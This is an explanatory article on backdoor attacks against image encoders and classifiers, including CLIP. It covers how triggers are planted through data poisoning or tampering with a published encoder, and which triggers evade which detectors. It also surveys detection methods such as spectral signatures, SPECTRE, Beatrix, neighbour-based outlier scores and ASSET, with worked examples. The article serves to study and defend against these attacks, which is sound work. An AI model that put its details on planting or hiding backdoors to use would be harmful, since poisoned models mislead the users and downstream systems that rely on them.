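# Detecting backdoor-triggered inputs without access to a model's training data

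## What is a backdoor, and what can the user of a downloaded model see?

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a trigger, such as a small sticker in a photograph or a particular phrase in a text. The trigger makes the model give an output that an attacker chose in advance, but the model works normally on all other inputs. Researchers have studied such attacks since at least 2017, mostly on models that process images. Many proposed defences rely on the fact that a model's internal representations of inputs with the trigger tend to be unusual. The best-known defences of this kind, including ASSET, work on the model's training data, which someone who downloads a finished model rarely has. It is an open question how well that person can detect inputs with the trigger using some other dataset, or only the model.

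### A cat among the aeroplanes

Suppose a user downloads an image encoder to build software that sorts photographs. An image encoder is a neural network that turns an image into a list of numbers, called its embedding. Tao, Wang and colleagues use embeddings of 512 numbers in *Distribution Preserving Backdoor Attack in Self-supervised Learning*. Using these numbers as coordinates makes each image a point in a space called the representation space.

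Training arranges this space so that similar images normally lie close together. The usual method in this literature is contrastive learning. The developer makes two altered copies of each image, for example by cropping or blurring it, and trains the encoder to give the two copies similar embeddings and different images dissimilar ones. OpenAI trained its CLIP encoder in a related way on 400 million pairs of images and captions. "Close" usually means a high cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

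To turn an embedding into a label, the user still has to train a small program, called a downstream classifier, on top of the encoder. The classifier learns from some labelled pictures that points in one region represent cats and points in another represent aeroplanes.

Suppose someone pastes a small patch into the corner of a cat photograph. A person still sees a cat. In the example from *DeDe* (Hou, Li and Yao, 2024), a backdoored encoder gives the patched picture an embedding in the aeroplane region. The classifier receives only this embedding, so it answers "aeroplane" even though nobody has tampered with the classifier itself. A clean encoder would put the same patched picture among the cats. The misbehaviour appears only when the encoder has been altered and the input contains the trigger.

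A backdoor differs from an adversarial example, which is a slightly altered input that causes a model that nobody sabotaged to fail. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) compares adversarial examples to bugs in such a model. With a backdoor, the attacker chooses the trigger freely and builds the response to it into the model.

### Why ordinary testing finds nothing

Testing a downloaded model on clean inputs does little to reveal a backdoor, as Gu and colleagues showed with detectors of US road signs. A detector trained without a backdoor reached an average accuracy of 90.0% on clean images. Three backdoored versions, each with a different sticker as its trigger, reached 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%. Yet all three classified more than 90% of the stop signs that carried the sticker as speed-limit signs. The researchers also put a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign, and a backdoored model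 labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

Retraining the model for a new task did not remove the backdoor either. When Gu and colleagues adapted a backdoored model for US road signs to Swedish ones, it scored 74.9% on clean images, slightly better than the 72.7% of a baseline without the backdoor. With the trigger present, its accuracy fell to 61.6%.

A user is also unlikely to find the trigger by chance. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes a backdoor that made a face-recognition system identify anyone wearing a certain pair of glasses as a person the attacker had chosen. A different pair did not trigger the backdoor.

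The user of a downloaded encoder can run any image through it, read the embedding, inspect the weights and measure accuracy on test images. They have no record of the training and no sample of any trigger, and they do not know whether one exists.

### Two ways in

One way to plant a backdoor is to alter the training data. Developers collect pretraining data, the large dataset on which they first train a model, from the public web, usually without checking each image. An attacker can therefore post altered images online for them to collect. *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) describes an attack that pastes a patch onto images from a single category, such as aeroplanes. The encoder learns to associate the patch with that category, so it later represents a patched picture of a cat much as it represents aeroplanes. Each altered training image is called a poisoned sample, and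 the poison ratio is the share of the dataset made up of poisoned samples.

That ratio can be very small. Chen and colleagues added around 50 poisoned samples to a set of about 600,000 face images, which was enough for the attack to succeed on more than 90% of triggered inputs. They assumed an attacker who knows nothing about the model and does not interfere with the training process.

An attacker can also tamper with the model itself before the user gets it. In *BadEncoder*, Jia, Liu and Gong (2021) consider two kinds of attacker: a provider who adds a backdoor to its own encoder, and a third party who adds one to another provider's clean encoder and republishes it, for instance on GitHub. In one of their tests, 99% of triggered images got the attacker's chosen label, and accuracy on clean images dropped by no more than one percentage point in most cases.

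If a third party tampered with the encoder after training, the original pretraining data may be clean, and a defender could search all of it without finding any sign of the backdoor.

Tampering with an encoder directly also gives the attacker finer control than poisoning its training data. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, tested two data-poisoning attacks on CLIP encoders and found that the average cosine similarity between triggered images and a particular target picture rose by at most about 0.03. That may be enough to make a classifier label a cat as an aeroplane, but not to reproduce a specific scene. Many vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, use a published encoder without changing it, so a tampered encoder can make them describe, fluently and at length, a different picture from the one they were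 given.

### What the triggers look like

Eight attacks recur in the tests of detectors, and their triggers range from obvious to invisible.

- BadNets uses a small visible mark, such as a few bright pixels in a corner or a sticker on a road sign.
- The blended attack of Chen and colleagues lays a second image, a cartoon or random noise, faintly over the whole picture.
- Narcissus, which Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *Narcissus*, introduced, adds a faint, grainy pattern and is a clean-label attack, meaning that the poisoned images keep labels that look correct to a person checking them.
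- CTRL, the subject of Li, Pang and colleagues (2022), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, shifts fine colour frequencies across the whole image, which the eye does not notice.
- BadEncoder uses a plain patch, typically a white square in the bottom-right corner.
- DRUPE, the attack of Tao and colleagues, also uses a small patch, but the attacker has shaped the encoder so that the embeddings of triggered images resemble clean ones.
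- BadCLIP targets CLIP with a trigger that a computer has optimised. Hou and colleagues class it as invisible, while Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BackdoorIDS*, describe it as a patch.
- BadVision, from Liu and Zhang, covers the image with imperceptible noise and makes any picture look to the encoder like one chosen picture.

A detector that does well on white-square triggers may fail on triggers made of noise spread over the whole image, so a result against one attack is weak evidence about others.

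### Three different jobs called detection

Li and colleagues divide defences into three kinds, which are easy to confuse because all three are called backdoor detection.

Filtering a training set means finding the poisoned samples so that the developer can delete them and train on the rest. This is a job for whoever trains the model, and ASSET was designed for it.

Inspecting inputs at use means running a check alongside the finished model that judges each picture as it arrives and raises an alarm if that picture looks suspicious. This is the check that would stop the wrong answer for the user with the cat photograph.

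Inspecting the model means deciding once, for the whole model, whether it has a backdoor, and sometimes guessing what the trigger looks like. For example, *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) reports that an existing method reached a detection accuracy of 4% on classifiers built on DRUPE encoders, and the improved version reached 60%.

A tool that does one of these jobs well can fail at another. Hou and colleagues tested DECREE, a tool for inspecting encoders, on an encoder with the BadEncoder backdoor, and it correctly identified the backdoor. They then adapted it to score single images, which it was not designed to do. It flagged 46.4% of the triggered images and 70.6% of the clean ones, which is worse than guessing. A user with DECREE would therefore know to discard the encoder, but could not keep using the encoder and rely on DECREE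 to screen out triggered images.

### How much the defender has to work with

*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) separates defenders who can inspect the training data from those who have only the model, and defenders who can inspect the model's internals from those who can only query it. For triggered inputs, it helps to use finer levels of access, ordered from most to least.

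1. Full training data. The defender can examine every sample the developer used.
2. A clean sample of the training data. This is a small set from the same source that the defender knows to be free of poison. ASSET needs one, its base set, in addition to the dataset it searches.
3. Other data. The defender has an auxiliary dataset, meaning images from another source, such as a public collection. DeDe can work from here.
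4. The model alone. The defender has the suspect encoder and the input in question, and no other data. Huang and colleagues call detection under these conditions zero-shot, and they designed BackdoorIDS for it.
5. The model's outputs alone. The model runs on someone else's computer, and the defender can only send inputs and read what comes back.

Someone who downloads an encoder is usually on the third or fourth rung. Public image collections are easy to get, but they may not resemble the missing pretraining data closely enough.

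The boundary between the bottom two rungs is not sharp. BackdoorIDS needs only the embeddings of altered copies of the input, so in principle it could also run on a remote service that returns embeddings. A service that returns only a label, such as "cat" or "aeroplane", provides much less information. PatchProcessing, an older method, uses these labels by dropping or shuffling pieces of the picture and checking whether the predicted label changes.

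More access to a model and its training data does not always mean more protection. If a third party tampered with an encoder that had been trained on clean data, filtering that data will not reveal the backdoor, but checking incoming inputs can still work.

### Counting hits and false alarms

Huang and colleagues published the counts from one of their tests, in which they ran BackdoorIDS on traffic-sign images with an encoder that carried the DRUPE backdoor. About 5% of the images had the trigger.

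| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered images | 523 | 109 | 632 |
| Clean images | 2,138 | 9,860 | 11,998 |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of triggered images that the detector flags, here 523 / 632, or 82.75%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean images that it wrongly flags, here 2,138 / 11,998, or 17.8%. Neither number means much alone, since a detector that flags everything has a TPR and an FPR of 100%. The definitions are the same for training-set filters, with poisoned samples in place of triggered images.

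Many detectors give each input a suspicion score and flag those that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more triggered inputs but also flags more clean ones, so a single pair of TPR and FPR describes only one threshold. The AUC summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that the detector scores a random triggered input above a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Users of the detector still have to choose a threshold, which the AUC does not provide.

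The classifier and its encoder together form a function f, and T(x) is the input x with the trigger added. The attack success rate (ASR) is the probability that f(T(x)) is the attacker's chosen label, and clean accuracy is the probability that f(x) is the correct label for an ordinary input. The ASR depends heavily on the setting. With the same training method and a poison ratio of 1%, CTRL reached 85.3% on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes, but only 20.4% on the more varied ImageNet-100.

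Some triggered inputs that escape detection still fail as attacks. In the DRUPE test, 89.51% of the triggered images that BackdoorIDS caught would have produced the attacker's label, compared with 48.98% of those it missed. So about 53 of the 632 triggered images both escaped detection and produced the attacker's label.

False alarms also reduce accuracy on clean images. Huang and colleagues count every flagged clean image as an error, and by that measure accuracy fell from 74.99% without a defence to 55.95% with one. The counts in the table imply a smaller fall, to about 64%. The paper's main results also give a false-positive rate of 19.18%, while the counts give 17.8%. The figures may come from separate runs. Either way, the user loses at least a tenth of the correct answers on clean images.

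## Why do poisoned samples stand apart in a model's representation space?

When an attacker plants a backdoor through the training data, triggered images tend to get unusual embeddings because of how training treats the trigger.

Suppose a developer trains a classifier on labelled photographs, 500 of which show cars with a brown pixel in the middle but are labelled "cat". Wheels and windscreens don't help the network predict "cat", because the dataset also contains thousands of ordinary cars labelled "automobile". Only the pixel helps, so training strengthens the network's response to it until that response outweighs the rest of the picture. All the altered cars share this response, which shifts their embeddings in the same direction. The embeddings of real cats lack this shift because the network classifies them by their fur and ears. Both groups end up on the "cat" side of the decision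 boundary, but training doesn't force their embeddings to overlap.

Captions can have the same effect as labels. CLIP training pulls each image's embedding towards the embedding of its caption. If an attacker puts the same patch on many unrelated pictures and captions them all "a photo of a banana", the patch is the only feature of the pictures that predicts the caption, so their embeddings cluster. The clustering is probably weaker when training uses neither labels nor captions, because the trigger is then only one of several features that make two altered copies of an image easy to match.

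Two early experiments support the idea that training creates the separation. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) ran their detector on the pixels of CIFAR-10 images and found the signal too weak to detect, but the same detector worked on the network's internal representations. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) sorted handwritten digits into clean and poisoned groups with 58.6% accuracy using the raw images and 99.97% using the network's activations, the numbers its internal units produce for an input.

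### Activation clustering

The method of Chen, Carvalho and colleagues needs no clean data. The defender trains a network on the untrusted dataset, runs every training sample through it and records the activations of the last hidden layer. The defender then groups the samples by label, reduces the activations to about ten dimensions, and uses k-means to split each label's samples into two clusters. K-means is an algorithm that places two centres and assigns every point to the nearer one.

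K-means returns two clusters whether or not there is any poison, so the defender still has to decide whether one of them is suspicious. The paper offers three tests:

- Retrain the network without one of the clusters and let it classify the missing samples. When the researchers did this with poisoned digits that carried the label 0, the new network gave 90% of them their true label and only 1% the label 0. For a clean cluster of zeros, 96% came back as 0.
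- Compare the sizes. With 15% poison, the small cluster usually held about 15% of the samples. Clean classes split more evenly, at worst 70 to 30.
- Compute the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the points. Clean classes scored at most 0.11 and most poisoned classes at least 0.15, but two poisoned classes scored 0.10 and 0.09, so no threshold separated them all.

The clustering found every poisoned sample, without false alarms, in a set of traffic signs and in a set of film reviews where the trigger was the made-up signature "travelerthehorse". It was also 99.9% accurate when the researchers merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with 4s, 5s and 6s. They explain that the network has to learn to tell a 4 from a 7 for its ordinary task, but never has to tell a 7 from an 8 if both have the same label. The poisoned 4s therefore stay close to the genuine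 4s, away from the class whose label they carry.

These were easy datasets with conspicuous triggers. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that samples with subtler triggers, such as a single altered pixel on CIFAR-10, separate poorly from clean samples in the feature space.

### Spectral signatures

Tran and colleagues look for a direction instead of a cluster. Among all the samples with one label, a group of poisoned samples that has shifted the same way stretches the cloud of embeddings in that direction. The defender computes the mean embedding R̄ for the label, subtracts it from each embedding R(x), and finds the top singular vector v, the direction in which the centred embeddings vary most. The suspicion score is the squared projection on that direction:

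score(x) = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)²

Suppose five images have embeddings of two numbers each, with mean (1, 0). The centred embeddings vary most along the horizontal axis, so v = (1, 0).

| Image | Embedding | Centred embedding | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, clean | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | 1 |
| B, clean | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) | 1 |
| C, clean | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| D, clean | (−1, 0) | (−2, 0) | 4 |
| E, poisoned | (5, 0) | (4, 0) | 16 |

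The defender takes the largest number of poisoned samples they expect, removes 1.5 times that many, starting with the highest-scoring, and retrains the model from scratch. The extra margin discards some clean data, and the defender has to guess the poison ratio.

The paper also proves a sufficient condition for this to work. Let ε be the share of poisoned samples within the label, which must be below one half, and let σ² be an upper limit on the variance of the clean and of the poisoned embeddings in any direction. The score separates the two groups, apart from a small share of errors, if the squared distance between their means is at least 6σ²/ε. This requires a distance of about 11σ at ε = 5% and about 24σ at 1%, though the method may also work at shorter distances. Rare poison is hard to find this way because a handful of samples adds little to the overall spread of the embeddings.

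In the main tests on CIFAR-10, with 250 or 500 poisoned images added to a class of 5,000, one round of removal left no poisoned images in nine of sixteen cases. In the worst case, 57 of 250 remained, but the attack success rate still fell from 74.2% to 2.0% after retraining. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) studies the same procedure on models of source code.

### SPECTRE and the direction that hides the trigger

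Embeddings do not always vary most in the direction of the trigger. Suppose clean images A and B in the example were at (0, 5) and (0, −5). The embeddings would then vary most along the vertical axis, so A and B would each score 25 and the poisoned image E would score 0.

Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) found in *SPECTRE* that this is common in real embeddings. In one attack with a single-pixel trigger, the backdoor began to work at around 64 poisoned images, but the spectral score removed it completely only when there were 512 or more. Between 64 and 256, filtering discarded clean images and made the attack succeed more often than with no defence.

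Their remedy is whitening, which rescales the space so that the clean data varies equally in every direction. In the altered example, the clean images have a variance of 0.5 horizontally and 12.5 vertically. After dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation, all four clean images are 1.4 from the centre and E is 7.1 from it. The direction of greatest variation is horizontal again, and E scores 50 while no clean image scores more than 2.

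The defender does not know which samples are clean, so SPECTRE estimates the mean and variance with robust statistics, which a minority of bad samples cannot distort much. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) shows that whitening with an ordinary estimate, which includes the poisoned samples, makes the variance equal in every direction. The search for the direction of greatest variance then returns an essentially random one.

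Robust estimation needs many samples per dimension, and Hayase and colleagues had 5,000 images per class with embeddings of 4,096 numbers. They first reduce the embeddings to k dimensions, with an algorithm to choose k, since a poor choice can make the method fail completely. After whitening, they score each embedding h by

score(h) = hᵀQh / Tr(Q), where Q = exp(α(S − I) / (‖S‖ − 1))

S is the covariance matrix of the whitened embeddings, I is the identity matrix, and ‖S‖ is the largest variance in any direction. With α = 0 the score depends only on the distance from the centre, and as α grows it approaches the squared projection on the top direction. The researchers use α = 4, which weights the top directions heavily without relying on only one. In a test with 500 poisoned images, scoring by distance alone missed 3, scoring by the top direction alone missed 118, and scoring with α = 4 missed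 none. When the attacker split 250 poisoned images between two pixel triggers, so that no single direction captured them all, scoring with α = 4 still missed 30.

### Beatrix and triggers that change with each image

Some attacks generate a different trigger for every image, so the poisoned samples have less in common and their mean is closer to that of the clean samples. *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2022) also questions SPECTRE's assumption that clean embeddings follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, since about 60% of the features tested did not.

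Beatrix uses the relations between features. For an input with activations a₁, a₂ and so on, it computes a Gram matrix, whose entries are the products aᵢaⱼ for every pair. A cat photograph might have amounts of "fur" and "road surface" that are each normal for cats but rarely occur together, and the product reflects that combination. Beatrix also uses higher-order versions, which give more weight to strong activations by raising the activations to a power p before multiplying and then taking the p-th root. It estimates the usual range of these values for each class from a small clean set, using a measure of deviation that a few extreme values cannot distort. It then flags an input whose values are abnormal for its predicted class.

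Ma and colleagues report that Beatrix achieves an F1 score of 91.1% against triggers that vary by image, compared with 36.9% for the best earlier method. The F1 score combines the share of triggered inputs that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Unlike activation clustering and the spectral methods, Beatrix is also designed to check inputs as they arrive at a finished model.

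### Distant neighbours in CLIP's training data

The detectors described so far were built for classifiers with labelled data, but CLIP has no classes. Poisoning 0.01% of its web-scale training data is enough for a nearly perfect attack, and *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that an attacker can do this for $10. Such datasets are often lists of links, so the attacker can buy expired domains that the links still point to.

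They found that general-purpose outlier detection methods that long predate CLIP identify most of these poisoned samples. The simplest is k-dist, the distance D(q) from a point q to its k-th nearest neighbour. A large D(q) means that q has few points near it.

Some regions of a representation space are sparse anyway, so an ordinary picture of an unusual subject can also have a large D(q). The simplified local outlier factor (SLOF) corrects for this by comparing the point with its own neighbours:

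SLOF(q) = (1/k) Σ D(q) / D(o), summed over the k nearest neighbours o of q

If q is 0.6 from its k-th neighbour, and each of its neighbours is 0.3 from its own k-th neighbour, SLOF is 2. A value near 1 means q is about as isolated as the points around it.

Dimensionality-aware outlier detection (DAO) adds an exponent:

DAO(q) = (1/k) Σ (D(q) / D(o))^LID(o)

LID(o), the local intrinsic dimensionality around o, describes how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance from o. Doubling the radius gives four times as many neighbours on a flat sheet, where the LID is 2, and eight times as many in a solid volume, where the LID is 3. In a three-dimensional neighbourhood, a distance ratio of 2 therefore means a density eight times lower, so DAO is 8 where SLOF is 2. SLOF is the special case of DAO in which every LID equals 1.

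The defender trains CLIP on the untrusted data, draws random batches from it, and scores each image against the other images and captions in its batch. In the full dataset, a poisoned image might have hundreds of poisoned neighbours close by, but a random batch usually contains none of them. At a poison ratio of 0.01%, if one image in a batch of 1,024 is poisoned, the probability that the other 1,023 are all clean is 0.9999^1023, or about 90%. The poisoned image's nearest neighbours are then clean images that are far away, while a clean picture of a beach still has other beach pictures nearby.

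If this argument is right, detection should get worse when poisoned samples are common. With the researchers' settings of k = 16 and batches of 2,048, a poison ratio of 10% puts about 205 poisoned images in each batch, enough to fill a neighbourhood of 16. SLOF's AUC fell from 99.86% at a ratio of 0.01% to 63.00% at 10%, and raising k to 256 brought it up to 99.99%. But at a ratio of 5%, the roughly 100 poisoned images per batch are also enough to fill the neighbourhood, and SLOF still reached 99.87% with k = 16, so rarity in the batch cannot be the whole explanation. Huang, Erfani and colleagues also describe the poisoned region as less dense than the clean ones, which would help to explain the result.

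The experiments used 2.3 million image-caption pairs from the CC3M dataset to train models with two kinds of image encoder, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. The poison ratio was 0.1%, except for the clean-label attack (0.07%) and the patch on ResNet-50 (0.01%). On ResNet-50 the three measures differed by less than half a percentage point, so the table gives only SLOF for that encoder. All figures in the table are percentages.

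| Attack | ASR, ResNet-50 | SLOF AUC, ResNet-50 | ASR, ViT | k-dist AUC, ViT | SLOF AUC, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100.0 | 99.86 | 99.8 | 98.48 | 96.42 |
| Patch, clean-label | 95.0 | 97.10 | 19.0 | 69.22 | 71.48 |
| Photo filter | 78.7 | 99.61 | 41.4 | 99.06 | 97.71 |
| WaNet (slight warping) | 83.8 | 99.85 | 12.2 | 98.45 | 96.59 |
| Blended image | 75.9 | 99.88 | 95.8 | 99.68 | 88.43 |
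| Periodic pattern | 67.3 | 99.69 | 82.9 | 99.33 | 97.33 |
| BLTO (computer-generated) | 98.3 | 99.86 | 13.2 | 91.24 | 94.36 |
| Three triggers, one target | 79.5 | 99.66 | 28.5 | 95.50 | 96.59 |
| Three triggers, several targets | 74.7 | 98.74 | 36.2 | 78.28 | 86.16 |

Detection is weakest for the clean-label attack, which puts the patch only on pictures whose captions already mention bananas. Those pictures keep their varied captions, and many presumably do show bananas, so the model relies less on the patch during training. The attack also mostly failed on ViT, with a success rate of 19%, but that alone doesn't explain the weak detection, because WaNet succeeded even less often on ViT and was easy to find. Detection clearly depends on the encoder, so a developer can filter the data with a ResNet-50 and then train any other encoder on what remains.

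Methods designed for backdoors did worse. On the ResNet-50 patch attack, Anti-Backdoor Learning, which looks for samples that a model learns unusually easily, had an AUC of 27.86%, well below chance. Cognitive Distillation, which searches for the smallest part of an image that preserves the model's output, reached 97.17% but fell to 48.68% on the clean-label version. It also took 11.2 hours on four Nvidia A100 processors, whereas the neighbour-based methods took about 15 minutes. Neither time includes training the CLIP model, which took around 100 GPU-hours for each attack.

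To test filtering as a defence, the researchers removed the 10% of the data with the highest DAO scores and retrained a ResNet-50 model. The attack success rate fell from 100% to 0% for the patch, from 95% to 0% for its clean-label version and from 83.8% to 0.5% for WaNet. It was still 9.6% for the photo filter and 15.0% for the attack using three triggers with several targets. Adding a second training objective, which compares images with one another, reduced both to 0.3% or less. Accuracy on clean ImageNet images fell by at most one percentage point, from a starting level of only 16 to 17%. The drop was small partly because much of the discarded data was junk, such as placeholder images reading "this image is no longer available" paired with unrelated captions.

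High scores also exposed a backdoor that nobody seems to have planted. The most isolated images in CC3M included near-identical pictures captioned "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon", which appear 798 times, about 0.03% of the dataset. The researchers used optimisation to search for a pattern that makes a model match any image to that caption. When they pasted the pattern onto ImageNet pictures, it worked 92.38% of the time on their own model. A pattern recovered from a public OpenCLIP model, trained on the larger CC12M dataset, worked 98.92% of the time.

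Optimisation can sometimes find such patterns in clean models too, so the researchers repeated the search for "a photo of great white shark", with success rates of only 45.37% and 13.09%. The comparison favours the backdoor explanation, but it is not exact because the cake search started from one of the cake pictures and the shark searches started from random noise.

### Failures without an attacker's evasion

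Some attackers shape poisoned samples to look ordinary. For example, spectral scores identified no poisoned images in most pairs of classes under the attack in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019). The separation can also disappear when the attacker isn't trying to evade detection.

*ASSET*, by Pan, Zeng and colleagues (2023), introduces a detector that actively drives clean and poisoned samples apart. They first tested the earlier methods under different kinds of training. The table gives some of those methods' true positive rates on CIFAR-10, in percent.

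| Training and attack | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE | Beatrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled, from scratch: BadNets, 5% poison | 90.5 | 95.6 | 96.9 | 93.8 |
| Labelled, from scratch: WaNet, 10% | 8.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 82.2 |
| Labelled, from scratch: Narcissus, 0.05% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.0 |
| Unlabelled: coloured square | 9.9 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Unlabelled: CTRL, 1% | 36.8 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 73.4 |
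| Fine-tuning all layers: BadNets, 20% | 21.6 | 82.3 | 85.1 | 64.4 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer: blended, 20% | 0.6 | 11.6 | 68.5 | 13.1 |

Even the good numbers can mislead. Activation clustering caught 90.5% of the BadNets samples but also flagged 40.1% of the clean ones.

High poison ratios make even a familiar trigger harder to detect. When half of the dataset, 25,000 images, carried the BadNets trigger, the spectral score missed 7,963 of them, activation clustering 774, Beatrix 264 and SPECTRE 158. SPECTRE removed more than 99% of the poison, but Pan and colleagues found that as few as 30 remaining samples can keep the attack success rate above 30%. They suggest that the clean and poisoned distributions become closer as the amount of poison increases. The proof behind the spectral score also assumes that poisoned images are a minority of those with a given label. CIFAR-10 has only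 5,000 training images per class, so if all the poisoned images carry one label, they far outnumber the clean ones.

Unlabelled training removes the classes that these methods depend on, so Pan and colleagues had to run activation clustering and Beatrix on all the training images together instead of one class at a time. The largest differences in that mixture are probably between categories such as animals and vehicles, which would hide a smaller shift caused by a trigger. The coloured-square attack also succeeded less than 20% of the time, so the encoder had learned little response to the trigger for a detector to find. CTRL succeeded 81.4% of the time, but the spectral score and SPECTRE still missed almost all of its poisoned images.

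This seems to conflict with the results on CLIP, which also trains without class labels. The captions are probably the reason, because in most of the CLIP attacks the attacker rewrote them to name the target, which gives the trigger a signal nearly as strong as a false label. Comparing each image with its neighbours cannot be the only advantage, because isolation forest, an older method that looks for outliers in the data as a whole, reached an AUC of 99.73% on the ResNet-50 patch attack.

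Fine-tuning a clean pretrained model on a small poisoned dataset also weakens the separation. Pan and colleagues plotted the embeddings and found that clean and poisoned samples overlapped more than after training from scratch, which they attribute to what the model learned in pretraining. The effect should be greatest when the developer retrains only the last layer, since the embeddings then come from a network that has never learned the trigger. A backdoored encoder has learned the trigger, but its user has no poisoned dataset to search.

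### Samples to compare with

Every method in this section compares a sample with a population of others. Activation clustering, the spectral score and SPECTRE need the training samples of a whole class, including enough poisoned ones to form a cluster or increase the variation in one direction. They can't be applied to a single image on its own, because it has neither clusters nor a direction of greatest variation. The neighbour-based methods need only a batch of other embeddings, and in principle the point q could be a new image instead of a training image.

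Beatrix (Ma et al.) scores new inputs against a separate reference set. The set can be small but must be clean. It must also cover each class the model predicts, because Beatrix computes a normal range for each one. This makes Beatrix better suited to the owner of a classifier than to someone with a general-purpose encoder.

Two other tests replaced the training set with a reference set. Both failed, but neither result is conclusive. *Marksman Backdoor* (2022), which presents an attack that can target any class, describes a spectral score computed along a direction fitted to a small set of clean samples. The scores of 500 triggered and 5,000 clean images overlapped. But that direction is the one in which the clean samples differ most, and as the example with A and B shows, a trigger may leave no trace there. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) ran activation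 clustering on held-out validation images and could not tell sets with triggered images from clean sets. But these were natural backdoors, patterns that happen to change the output of a model nobody poisoned, so training had never pulled together samples with a planted trigger.

Ma and colleagues treat triggered inputs as a special case of out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike the data a model learned from. If the reference images come from a public collection and differ from what the user's software normally receives, a clean photograph of an unfamiliar subject may lie as far from all of them as a triggered one.

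## How does ASSET find poisoned samples?

Activation clustering, the spectral score and SPECTRE use embeddings from ordinary training, so they find few poisoned samples when that training did not separate them from the clean ones. In Active Separation via Offset (ASSET), Pan and colleagues train a second network, the detector, specifically to separate the two.

The defender starts with a suspect training set and a much smaller base set of samples known to be clean. The defender trains a detector to lower a loss (a penalty score) on the base set and raise the same loss on the suspect set. The clean samples in the suspect set resemble those in the base set, so for them the two changes roughly cancel. The poisoned samples resemble nothing in the base set, so their loss only goes up. The defender deletes the samples with a high loss and trains the real model on the rest.

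ASSET therefore sorts a dataset before someone retrains a model on it. Pan and colleagues did not design it to judge single inputs to a finished model. According to Gao, Peng and colleagues (2025) in *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?*, detectors that check inputs while the model is in use are better suited to a defender who has only the model and a small clean dataset.

Pan and colleagues assume that the defender has the whole training set and that the attacker has poisoned at most half of it. The base set needs no labels, but it must be clean. Oprea (2023), in *Seminar in Computer Security*, calls this requirement the method's limitation.

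### Lowering and raising the same loss

For each image, the detector outputs k numbers called logits, one per class. A classifier would normally choose the class with the largest logit. ASSET's basic loss is the variance of the logits, which measures how much they differ from one another:

L_var = (1/k) Σ (zᵢ − z̄)², summed over the k logits zᵢ, where z̄ is their mean

For a detector with three classes, the logits (0.1, 0, −0.1) have a mean of 0, so the loss is (0.01 + 0 + 0.01) / 3, or about 0.007. The logits (4, −2, −2) also have a mean of 0, but the loss is (16 + 4 + 4) / 3 = 8. The first set converts to probabilities of 37%, 33% and 30%, while the second gives the first class a probability of 99.5%. The loss is low when the detector gives every class a similar probability and high when it gives some classes much higher probabilities than others, whether or not those classes are correct.

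The full objective is to find the detector weights θ that minimise

(average of L_min over the base set) − (average of L_max over the suspect set)

Because of the minus sign, this quantity is small when the loss is low on the base set and high on the suspect set. If the data has no labels, both L_min and L_max are the logit variance.

Pan and colleagues found that optimising both parts at once was unstable, so they alternate. The detector takes one training step that lowers the loss on a small batch from the base set, then one that raises it on a batch from the suspect set. Alternating was stable in their experiments, but they have no theory of when it converges.

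For labelled data, ASSET replaces L_max with cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, because it separates poisoned samples from clean ones faster. Cross-entropy is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the detector gives to the sample's label. If the detector spreads its probability evenly over ten classes, the loss is 2.30. Suppose the suspect set contains an image of a car with a trigger and the false label "cat". Raising the loss on this image lowers the probability of "cat", and at a probability of 0.1% the loss is 6.91. Clean samples should stay near 2.30.

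ASSET uses the variance of the logits as L_min even when the base set has labels. A small random batch may contain many images of one class and none of another, which makes cross-entropy fluctuate. Minimizing the variance sets the same goal for every image, flat logits, regardless of its class.

### Where a single loop fails

A little algebra shows why this simple version struggles with rare poison. Let ε be the poison ratio, C the average loss on clean samples and P the average loss on poisoned ones. If both parts of the objective use the same loss and the base set is representative, the objective is

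C − [(1 − ε)C + εP] = ε(C − P)

Making this small pushes P above C, but the push is proportional to ε, so it is a hundred times weaker at a poison ratio of 0.05% than at 5%. Random differences between batches don't shrink in the same way, so they can easily hide its effect. At 0.05%, or 25 poisoned images among 50,000, about 94% of batches of 128 images contain no poison.

Attacks that a network learns slowly, such as Narcissus and CTRL, require the detector to train for long enough to pick up the trigger. Meanwhile, a large network can memorise individual images and give a low loss to each image in the base set and a high loss to each image in the suspect set, whether clean or poisoned. This result is useless for detection, but it achieves the objective better than separating clean from poisoned samples does, because the factor ε no longer limits the difference.

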